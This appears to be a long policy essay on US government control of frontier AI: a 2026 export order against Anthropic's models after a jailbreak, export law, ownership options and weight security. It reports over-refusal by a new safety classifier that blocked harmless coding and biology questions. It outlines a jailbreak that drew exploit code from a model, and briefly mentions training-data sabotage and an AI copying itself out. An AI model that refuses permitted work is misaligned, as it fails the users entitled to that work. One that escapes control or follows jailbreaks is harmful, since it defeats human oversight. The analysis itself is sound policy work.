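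By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passed the blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported complaints that the model now refused basic questions in biology.

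### What the two sides still dispute

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, though Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

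If that comparison is right, Amazon's technique gave people no help they couldn't get elsewhere, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself. Officials also worried that a filter that misses one forbidden request may miss worse ones, and the comparison doesn't resolve that. Anthropic responds that it deliberately set the filter to block many harmless requests, so a small breach lets through only borderline tasks. According to Anthropic, researchers from CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The British result is more troubling for the company than Amazon's, but nobody has shown that it influenced the order.

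The two sides also disagree about what was said on the phone. Sacks says that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had received no details and never refused a fix. Both accounts could be partly true if Amodei refused to withdraw the model but was willing to repair it. The two sides also dispute whether someone told officials that Amodei was at a wellness retreat.

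Some officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, writes that the basis for this suspicion is unclear and that Anthropic says the White House never raised it. Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about whether the order punished the company for its earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. There was a technical reason to single out Anthropic, since the company itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. That reason is weaker for Fable 5, unless the jailbreak unlocked Mythos 5's abilities.

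### How export law reaches a model

US export controls cover physical goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Emailing a controlled chip design abroad is an export, and showing it to a foreigner inside the United States can be one too, under the deemed-export rule. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in Seattle, the law treats the employer as having sent it to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign.

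The Commerce Department usually lists controlled items in public rules. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and in private. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters about selling certain products to China. The letter to Anthropic was of the same kind but covered a far larger group of people.

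Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for barring users with no apparent link to those services, such as a hospital in Leeds.

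Using a model over the internet is also probably not an export, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the user receives only answers. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to control such access.

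A better argument for the government, Rozenshtein suggests, is that an answer helping someone build a cyberweapon may itself be controlled technology. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order covered whole models, not particular answers. Commerce might also argue that foreign developers can use a model's answers to train a copy of it, a practice called distillation. The essay doubts this argument too, because the export rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it. The government has a stronger case over Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly.

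A judge may never settle these questions, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets people challenge an agency for acting unreasonably or ignoring evidence. A challenger can still argue that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but courts give the government considerable leeway on national security, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned people who expected an easy win for Anthropic.

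A lawsuit against such an order can also end without a ruling if service is restored first. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Other export cases have ended similarly. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal as moot, meaning that no live dispute remained, after the State Department stopped refusing an exporter's licence applications. Courts can make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur but end too quickly to litigate, though a customer whose service is back has little reason to keep paying lawyers.

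### What the encryption cases decided

In the 1990s, the United States tried to control strong encryption software as a weapon by requiring licences to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech.

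In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on a federal appeals panel went further and held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not allow judicial review. They applied the safeguards that the Supreme Court had required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Under those safeguards, the censor must decide within a short, fixed time and go to court to justify the restriction, and the court must rule promptly.

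The panel's decision never became settled law. The appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before those judges reached a decision. In *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held that year that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether the licensing rules were valid. A judge in Washington had already upheld controls on a disk of encryption code in *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), although anyone could export a printed book containing the same code.

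These cases help a company that wants to publish code more than one that sells access to a model. The *Bernstein* panel relied on programmers' use of source code to exchange ideas, and it did not extend its ruling to the machine-readable form of a program. Nobody reads model weights that way, and Fable 5's users never see them. But users do read its answers, and people have a constitutional right to receive information as well as to speak. A court would probably be more willing to uphold an order that blocked only hacking help than one that also cut off answers about history and medicine. The June order cut off both, with no deadline and no stated standard, so it had some of the defects that troubled the panel.

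A security researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* observed that the encryption controls also failed in practice. Encryption programs were small, and once one copy was abroad, anyone could duplicate it. Anthropic, by contrast, held the only authorised copies of its weights and could switch off Fable 5 in an evening. The government can therefore withdraw a hosted model much more effectively than it could an encryption program, which makes limits on this power more important.

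### The order and the five questions

The record gives these answers to the five questions drawn from Bovens's definition of accountability:

1. *Who decides?* Lutnick signed the letter, so Congress knows whom to summon. But the Treasury secretary and White House officials joined the calls, and The Cairo Review describes agencies, developers and cloud companies improvising a decision together. Four House members, two from each party, had to ask who would decide on restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).
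2. *Under what law?* Lutnick named provisions of export law but no level of danger that would justify an order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected to the lack of published criteria. A rival developer could not have worked out whether its own model was next.
3. *Who is told?* Anthropic received the order without the evidence. The public could read it only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Two days later, the House members were still relying on public accounts and conversations with experts.
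4. *Who can reverse the decision?* In practice, only the administration could. When Lutnick eased the order, he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time".
5. *What follows abuse?* Anyone who wilfully violates the export statute can go to prison for up to 20 years. An official who issues an unfounded order risks a hostile hearing, an inspector general's inquiry or dismissal by a president who may have wanted the order.

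### Acting first and reviewing later

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for stopping access first and debating the technical merits later if officials believe that foreigners can use a jailbreak to obtain dangerous abilities. That is sensible when a delay of hours could be disastrous, but it doesn't justify skipping the debate afterwards.

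Other US emergency powers already let officials act immediately, subject to prompt review or a time limit. The Federal Aviation Administration can revoke an airline's certificate immediately. The airline then has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency, and a separate board has five days to rule on it. The attorney general can start an emergency wiretap in an intelligence case without a court order but must apply for one within seven days. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days.

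An AI law could borrow these deadlines. The table compares one possible schedule with what happened in June.

| Time after the order | Requirement | What happened in June |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | The company restricts or withdraws the model | Users lost access in under five hours |
| 24 hours | Officials give written reasons | Lutnick's letter contained none |
| 48 hours | Officials notify congressional committees | House members were asking for the basis on day six |
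| 5 days | A judge examines the evidence and upholds or cancels the order | No judge ruled |
| 14 days | The order expires unless the judge renews it | Controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days |

None of this would have delayed the shutdown. Clear authority might have sped it up, because officials spent much of that Friday asking Anthropic to act voluntarily.

With *written reasons*, Anthropic would have known what to fix. To avoid revealing a jailbreak, officials could give the technical details only to the company and the judge, and they could correct them later if their first guess was wrong. A common scale for rating jailbreaks would make the reasons easier to test. Anthropic and several partners are drafting one that scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique might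 score high on ease and low on added ability. Companies should not make the final decision on a scale that determines when the government may act against them, so an agency would need to adopt or amend it.

*Showing the evidence to a judge* would test whether the danger was real. Federal judges can already see classified material. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), an appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its wind farms. Few judges could assess a jailbreak without help, and many would defer to the government, so the court should be able to appoint its own expert. The government should have to bring the case, as *Freedman* required of film censors, because a company is unlikely to sue the official who can put its product back on sale.

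*A short time limit* prevents a temporary order from becoming permanent because nobody gets around to lifting it. But a repair may take longer than the limit. Anthropic's new classifier did not enter service until the end of June, so officials might have needed to renew the order on 26 June. They would then have had to explain why Fable 5 was still dangerous while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, was safe enough to return to approved users.

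*Notice to the legislature* takes little effort, and the War Powers Resolution already requires the president to report many military deployments to Congress within 48 hours. However, notice can leak, and a committee cannot cancel an order by itself. Legislators can still use these notices to spot a pattern, such as repeated orders against one company, and change the law or cut off funding.

*Narrower measures* would have spared many users who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Officials could first try the reported prompts on models already on sale, which should take hours. If a cheap rival gives the same answers, withdrawing one model achieves little. Officials could also have left Mythos 5 with its vetted users, since the reported flaw was in Fable 5's filters. But a narrower order often depends on the filter that has just failed, and trying several orders in turn could waste critical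 time. A law could let officials go straight to a full shutdown if they explain in writing why no narrower order would work.

*Compensation* is the hardest part to design. If a company earned $10 million a day from a model, an 18-day shutdown would cost it $180 million in sales. A government that had to pay for this would think harder before acting, but it might also hesitate in a real emergency, and taxpayers would sometimes pay a company that had released something unsafe. Companies have little claim to compensation under existing law. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building freeze did not automatically require it.

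Paying nothing can also harm safety. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the June order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. One compromise is to pay only when a judge finds that officials had no reasonable basis for the order when they issued it. Anthropic's claim would then depend partly on whether anyone in the government had tried Amazon's prompts on another model before 5:21 pm.

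## Taking ownership or founding a public project

The Commerce Department could stop people from using Fable 5, but that power would not have let it set Anthropic's research priorities, take a copy of the weights or decide what the company built next. A government that wants to do those things needs more control over the developer. US law and current proposals offer five ways to get it, which the table lists from the least control to the most.

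| Step | Legal basis in the United States | What the state gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Defense Production Act, while in force | First call on a product or service | Ownership, release authority and usually custody |
| Public shareholding | A contract with the company, or a tax law | Dividends, and perhaps votes, board seats or a veto | Custody and daily management |
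| Full purchase or seizure | An act of Congress, with compensation | Ownership, and through it release authority | Staff who can resign, and rented data centres |
| National laboratory | An act of Congress and yearly funding | Direction of the research | A hold on remaining private developers |
| Single central project | An act of Congress that also restricts private developers | All four powers over the country's leading models | A hold on foreign developers |

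### Priority orders

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to help supply the Korean War. Its best-known tool is the priority order, which makes a company do government work before its other work, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains. An agency could use one to get computing time ahead of a cloud company's commercial customers. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Officials can also use the Act to collect information. In 2023, according to the Cairo Review, the Biden administration used it to make developers of powerful models report safety-test results and large computing clusters.

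The Act is less useful for changing what a company sells. In February 2026 Anthropic said the Defense Department had threatened to use the Act to remove the company's two limits on military use. Commerce Department rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that both exceptions applied. The Defense Department could have replied that it wanted the existing product with two conditions removed from the contract. It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk instead, so no court had to decide between these arguments.

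The original Act also allowed the president to requisition property, but Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let that power expire in 1953. A priority order today could probably get the government answers from a model but not its weights, which Anthropic does not sell. The order would also leave Anthropic free to choose its other customers.

Even these powers are temporary. Most of them lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* gives 30 September 2026 as their next expiry date, and its report *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend them by five years. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that officials were still awarding money under the Act in October, including $42 million for a gas pipeline. The pipeline award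 shows how broadly a president can interpret "national defense", but it does not show that the power to issue priority orders survived, because the money came from a separate fund that lasts until September 2027.

### Public shareholdings

In June 2026, three months before the bill to ban superintelligence, Senator Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a half stake in each of the largest AI companies. It adapts an idea from *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. The bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the equity of companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. A public fund would hold the shares, and a seven-member commission would vote them. The president would choose the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no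 more than four could belong to one party.

With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any measure that needs a shareholder majority but could not pass one alone. But shareholders rarely vote on products, and directors and managers decide whether to release a model, so the commission's influence would depend mainly on its board seats. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that Sanders's plan guarantees the fund board seats. The number of seats would matter a great deal at a company like OpenAI, where a nonprofit foundation has had the right to appoint the directors since a 2025 restructuring.

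The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and to vote for these goals even at the company's expense. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that a business run this way can hardly stay profitable. For a dangerous capability, though, this duty is the most useful part of the bill, because it would let commissioners oppose a profitable release on safety grounds. But commissioners could justify almost any vote by citing one of the five goals, so it would be hard to hold them to account.

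The stake would also shrink. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and promises a yearly payout of 5%, which is $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares each year to fund the payout. Its stake would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the fund could sell shares regularly without losing influence because its stake would be so large. With 30%, the fund would still be influential, but it could no longer block a majority vote by itself. Congress could avoid this by letting the fund sell only nonvoting shares.

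The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The Trump administration also wants public stakes but prefers to negotiate them. In 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion (Hajdari, *Public ownership of AI*). In July 2026 OpenAI was in very early talks about giving the government 5% of the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI hoped other developers would do the same, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would.

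A negotiated stake gives the government only the control that the contract provides. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect such deals to produce shares without votes, which a later administration could give back without asking the public. The government's special stake in U.S. Steel, a "golden share", instead carries a veto over plant closures and certain other business decisions, SiliconANGLE notes. A golden share with a veto over model releases would give the state more control over dangerous capabilities than an ordinary 5% stake, and would cost far less than buying half the company. Without a statute, however, the president could use the veto for any reason.

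Any profitable stake also gives the government a reason to avoid restricting the company. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a part-owner cannot be a neutral regulator (reported in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Suppose withdrawing a model cut the value of a $1.75 trillion company by 10%. The public would lose $8.75 billion on a 5% stake and $87.5 billion on a 50% stake, and officials would face that loss while deciding whether the model was too dangerous to sell. Under Sanders's bill, the loss would also reduce the payments to every household. Separating the fund from the safety regulator would help, but the president would appoint the heads of both.

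### What a purchase would cost

The government could buy a developer from willing shareholders or take it by force of law. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation", which usually means market value. The president would need Congress to authorise the taking. When Truman seized the country's steel mills during a labour dispute in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so.

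Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. At that valuation, half the company would cost $875 billion. The United States budgeted roughly $1 trillion for national defence in fiscal year 2026, so buying half would take about ten and a half months of defence spending, and buying all of it would take 21 months. If the government borrowed the full price at 4.5%, it would pay about $79 billion a year in interest. The price could also change while Congress debated. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares had risen enough to add about $420 billion to the full price.

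Unlike most defence spending, this money would buy something the government could later sell. But if the government bought Anthropic to restrict its most dangerous models, those restrictions would reduce the company's value, and the government would still own only one developer. If a 50% stake in the companies covered by Sanders's bill is worth $7 trillion, buying them outright would cost about $14 trillion, or 14 years of defence spending.

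Ownership would not bring everything a frontier model needs. The Cairo Review points out that leading developers depend on contracts with cloud companies, chip suppliers and energy firms. A government that bought Anthropic would still rent some of the machines that hold the weights, and would have to secure custody of the weights separately. France had an easier task when it nationalised electricity in 1946. Hajdari reports that the industry was split among about 200 generating companies and 1,150 distributors. But their power stations and cables stayed where they were, whereas much of an AI company's value depends on researchers who can leave.

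### Why a share tax is cheaper and what courts might say

Congress does not have to compensate people for taxing them, so a share tax would avoid the purchase price. The company would issue new shares to the public fund, and each existing share would then represent a smaller part of the company. The drafting would need care, because if a company with 100 shares issued 50 more, the public would own 50 out of 150, or one third. To give the public half, it would have to issue 100.

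The main legal objection to Sanders's plan is that it would seize property without compensation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that if calling a seizure a tax made it legal, the government could take over someone's house the same way. Sanders's open wish to control the companies strengthens the objection, because taxes normally raise money and leave the owner in charge.

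In reply, Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. That case shows that a government can collect a tax in goods. It gives much weaker support for taking half of a company and its votes, since Maryland asked for a tenth of the shells and left the packers to run their businesses.

A separate objection is that the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population. Glogower (2024), in *The Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power*, describes this as impracticable or impossible for a modern tax. Wyoming has about 0.17% of the US population, so it would have to supply about $12 billion of a $7 trillion tax, even though it has no leading AI company. Sanders's bill calls the tax an excise, meaning a tax on an activity, which Congress need not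 divide this way. Opponents would argue that it taxes ownership. Brooks and Gamage, in *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, consider it uncertain how the Supreme Court would rule on such taxes.

The two objections could lead to different remedies. If a court found an invalid direct tax, it could stop the government from collecting it. The usual remedy for a taking is payment, so if the companies' owners won on the takings objection after the transfer, the government might have to return the shares or make the payment Congress had tried to avoid.

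### National laboratories and a central project

Another proposal is for the government to wait until the companies are cheap before taking them over. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose turning both companies into public laboratories if investors lose faith in them. Researchers would work in something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, while local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. The government could buy a bankrupt company's assets without a forced seizure, but Congress would still have to create the laboratory and fund it every year.

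Anthropic's stock market launch made that condition look unlikely to be met soon. The proposal also serves a broader purpose than controlling dangerous capabilities. Schneier and Sanders want public models to be open and transparent. If "open" includes the weights, that would be dangerous for a model that breaks into power grids, though attractive for one that helps people write letters. They would also cut pay to civil-service levels and let dissatisfied researchers leave. A national laboratory does not require civil-service pay. Private contractors or universities run all but one of the US Energy Department's 17 laboratories, so most of the staff are not civil servants and the operators have more freedom over pay.

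A single central project would go further by bringing the leading developers together under the government and restricting private work at the same level of capability. Without that restriction, the project would only add another holder of these capabilities. No current US law creates such a project, although a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures," according to The Cairo Review.

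*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with continued private development under light regulation. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI. They judge that a national project would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people would have the models and one authority could impose safeguards. But they think the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime would both rise from medium to high. The risk of losing control of the AI itself would be high either way. These ratings are informed opinions rather than measurements, but they show the tradeoff in a central project, which protects people from criminals and terrorists by giving a government more power. Proposals for an independent board and channels for dissent inside the project try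 to limit that power.

### The Atomic Energy Act

The United States has created a state monopoly of this kind before. During the Second World War the army ran the Manhattan Project, and in 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers keep a leading role. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against the bill. Congress instead passed one by Senator Brien McMahon, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

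The Atomic Energy Act gave control to five civilian commissioners, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. Their Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it. The Act also classed all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power as "restricted data", which was secret unless the commission released it. This applied even to discoveries that private scientists made without government help. In the gravest cases, people who disclosed restricted data could face the death penalty.

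In return, Congress set up an unusually strong committee to oversee the commission. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee could also draft legislation, which gave its questions more weight.

Much of this worked. The commission took over the bombs from the army in 1947, and the next year Truman turned down a military request to have them back. For a few years, civilians had custody of weapons that only the president could order the military to use. Government ownership did not slow weapons production, as the stockpile grew from about a dozen bombs in 1947 to more than a thousand in 1953. The commission managed this by relying on contractors such as General Electric and the University of California. It started with about 4,000 government workers and 38,000 contractor employees.

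Secrecy damaged oversight from the start. Congress wrote the Act without knowing that Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1943 to cooperate on atomic weapons. The Act ended most of that cooperation, and Britain built its own bomb. McMahon later told Churchill that the Act would have been different if Congress had seen the agreement. By 1949 McMahon was publicly asking whether Congress could make sensible decisions about defence when almost none of its members knew how many bombs the country had.

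The commission also used secrecy to protect itself. Doctors working for the atomic programme had injected plutonium into hospital patients, most of whom had not given informed consent. In a 1947 memo, the commission ordered officials to withhold documents on human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. A presidential advisory committee set out the full story only in 1995. A legal duty to inform Congress achieved little here, because legislators did not know what to ask about.

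The monopoly was less successful for civilian power. Companies had little reason to invest in reactors they could not own. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its electricity grid in June 1954. That August, Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let private companies build and own reactors under licence. The government kept its monopoly on weapons and, until 1964, its ownership of reactor fuel. But the same commission now had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics said it neglected safety, and Congress split it up in 1974.

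The 1954 compromise worked because a power station and a warhead are different objects, whereas Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Even if only the state were allowed to hold the version without safeguards, the company selling the safer version would still have weights that anyone could turn into the dangerous one. A similar split for AI would require the state either to hold the weights while the company sold access to the model, or to supervise the company's custody very closely.

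### International ownership

Also in 1946, American officials considered putting the dangerous parts of nuclear work under international ownership. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired a committee whose advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and were led by David Lilienthal, later the first head of the Atomic Energy Commission. Their report, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, argued roughly as follows:

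1. Nuclear power and nuclear bombs depend on the same materials and many of the same plants.
2. If countries own the plants and only promise not to make bombs, inspectors have to detect a diversion of material from work that is otherwise legal.
3. An international authority should therefore own the uranium mines and run the plants that produce bomb material. Countries could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence.
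4. Any national mine or enrichment plant would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors would not have to prove what its owner intended.

The authority would also do its own research, so that its staff would understand the technology as well as anyone trying to cheat. Its plants would be spread among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, it would still need perhaps a year to make bombs, giving the others time to respond.

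Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations that June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and refused to give up its veto in a United Nations where the United States had more allies. Stalin also had a secret bomb programme that inspectors would have exposed. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Historians disagree about whether a more generous offer would have succeeded.

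An AI version might put the largest data centres under international ownership and make any other data centre of that size a violation. This would keep the original plan's best feature but give much less warning. A country that seized a uranium mine would still have had to build a bomb, whereas one that seized a data centre with the weights inside could use the model that day. The AI version would also fail to control a capability that developers could reproduce with little computing power.

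In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that alone could develop the most advanced AI, while its members banned such work elsewhere. Others would leave ownership with countries and companies. The Cairo Review reports that Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, has suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly including China. That agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material that its members own, an arrangement that Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers considered inadequate but that has lasted because countries could accept it. An AI inspectorate would have to count chips and examine training records, because it could not count copies of a model's weights.

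Britain's plan is more modest and does not involve international ownership. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. G20 agreements are not usually legally binding, but the G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could establish how governments warn each other of an incident. Agreement on anything stronger looks unlikely while the US president opposes global control of AI.

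### The trade-off between competence and control

The trade-off that Johansen and Kruck describe applies to any dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. Private experts may make too little effort, or they may develop or use the technology in ways the government opposes, and the government has to guard against both. Strict control reduces the second problem but can make the first worse, because experts who need permission for every step work more slowly and may leave.

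Johansen and Kruck argue that a government's choice depends on how fast the technology is changing and how intensely the government is competing with other states. If both pressures are moderate, it pools resources with companies. Rapid change alone favours light rules, since officials cannot keep up, while intense rivalry alone favours building the state's own capacity. When both are strong, they expect strict rules for private companies, because the state needs the companies' skill and cannot risk leaving them alone.

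Both pressures were strong in 2026, yet the US government chose a voluntary review and added an emergency order and informal pressure. The theory may still prove right if Congress passes binding rules. But it rests on one country's experience, so it explains past changes of approach better than it predicts the next one.

China shows how much a government can control without owning the companies. According to The Cairo Review, officials there can review a company's data and security practices, require it to register its models, decide who gets computing power, and steer government contracts. State-owned companies build large computing centres that private developers depend on. China also uses very small shareholdings, as in 2021, when a state-backed investor took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and appointed one of its three directors.

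The Cairo Review expects China to continue in this way, because a takeover could drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs it needs. The government would consider seizing a company only in exceptional cases, such as a war over Taiwan or defiance by a crucial developer. Too much steering could also gradually make the companies less inventive. The Chinese system is a poor model of accountability. Officials and the Communist Party do much of their steering through private instructions, so outsiders often cannot tell who made a decision, and a company has no independent court in which to challenge it.

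### Signs of failure

Staff departures are the earliest warning that a laboratory is losing too much expertise under public control. Who leaves matters more than how many. A laboratory that loses a tenth of its staff may recover easily, unless they include most of the people who know how to train its largest models. An auditor could compare the departure rate among senior researchers with the rate before the takeover and ask where those researchers went. Those who join a foreign developer take their knowledge with them, so poor pay at a public laboratory can become a security problem. Sanders's bill could cause a similar loss at private companies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that half of any newly issued shares would go to the government, including shares issued to pay staff. A company would therefore have to issue $2 million in stock to give a researcher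 $1 million.

Slower work is harder to interpret, because slowing down may be the purpose. Spending three extra months testing a model for biological risks is part of a public laboratory's job, but waiting three months for permission to buy chips is not. Officials can tell these delays apart by recording the reason for each one, and by running the same tests on the laboratory's models and the best foreign and open-weight models. If the laboratory falls behind on defensive work, such as finding flaws in hospital software, the public is funding the monopoly without getting the protection it was meant to provide.

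A government can own an AI company without controlling it, and this failure is easy to overlook. OpenAI's board had full legal authority when it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A government that owned the company could face the same threat, and would be less able to resist if it relied on the company's models for its defence.

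The best way for a public owner to check that it controls a laboratory is to use its powers before an emergency. It could order the laboratory to withdraw a minor model for a day, or ask its own engineers to restart a model without help from the company's staff. It could also check whether its directors have ever changed a release that managers wanted. If the engineers cannot run the model and the directors have never changed a release, the managers still control the company the state bought.

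## Guarding the models and choosing who may use them

Changing a model's owner does not make the model harder to steal. Whoever has custody, whether a company, a ministry or a national laboratory, has to keep thieves out and decide who gets access. These jobs conflict because every approved user, contractor and tester is another person a thief can bribe, trick or impersonate.

### What a thief would want

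A model's weights are the obvious target for theft. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Some versions of a model are dangerous even before a thief strips out the safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies, lists several kinds that developers keep for their own use, including models without trained refusals, models that researchers have deliberately taught to misbehave, and models tuned to show how dangerous a capability could become. Developers may also hold back their strongest models. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic had one it did not plan to release. Withholding such a model prevents customers from misusing it but does not protect it from theft.

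Training methods are harder to protect than weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that a person can pass on a valuable method in a short conversation or a few lines of code. They identify 44 ways to steal such knowledge and recommend dividing it up so that few employees know a whole method. This slows research because researchers depend on talking to each other.

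Models need protection from sabotage as well as theft. An attacker who can alter the training data could plant a hidden weakness in a model that a government later relies on. The model itself may also be a threat. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) classes an AI system that tries to copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider threat, though the first draft contains no measures specifically against it.

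### How secure the developers are

The security of model weights is usually measured against five levels from RAND (2024), each defined by the attackers it should stop. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password |
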